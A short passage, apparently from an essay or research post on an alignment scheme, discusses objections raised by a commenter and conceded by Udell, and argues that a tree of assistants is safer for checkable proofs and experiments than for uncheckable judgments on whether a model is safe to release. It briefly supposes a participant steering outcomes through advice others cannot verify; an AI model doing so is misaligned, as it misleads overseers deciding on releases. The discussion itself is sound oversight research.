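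One possible defence is that the assistant will be useful enough before it reaches that point. The commenter had heard such arguments and found them too vague. Udell conceded that the model would find it hard to judge such cases correctly, and had also come to think that the method depends on already having very good tools for inspecting models.

These objections matter less for research that other people can check. An H who wants to influence the outcome can do little with a proof that others check line by line, or with an experiment they can repeat. H could do much more with an opinion on whether the next model is safe to release, because the people asking can't check it independently. A tree could therefore help with proofs and experiments even if nobody fully trusted it, but researchers would still have to decide for themselves whether to release the model.
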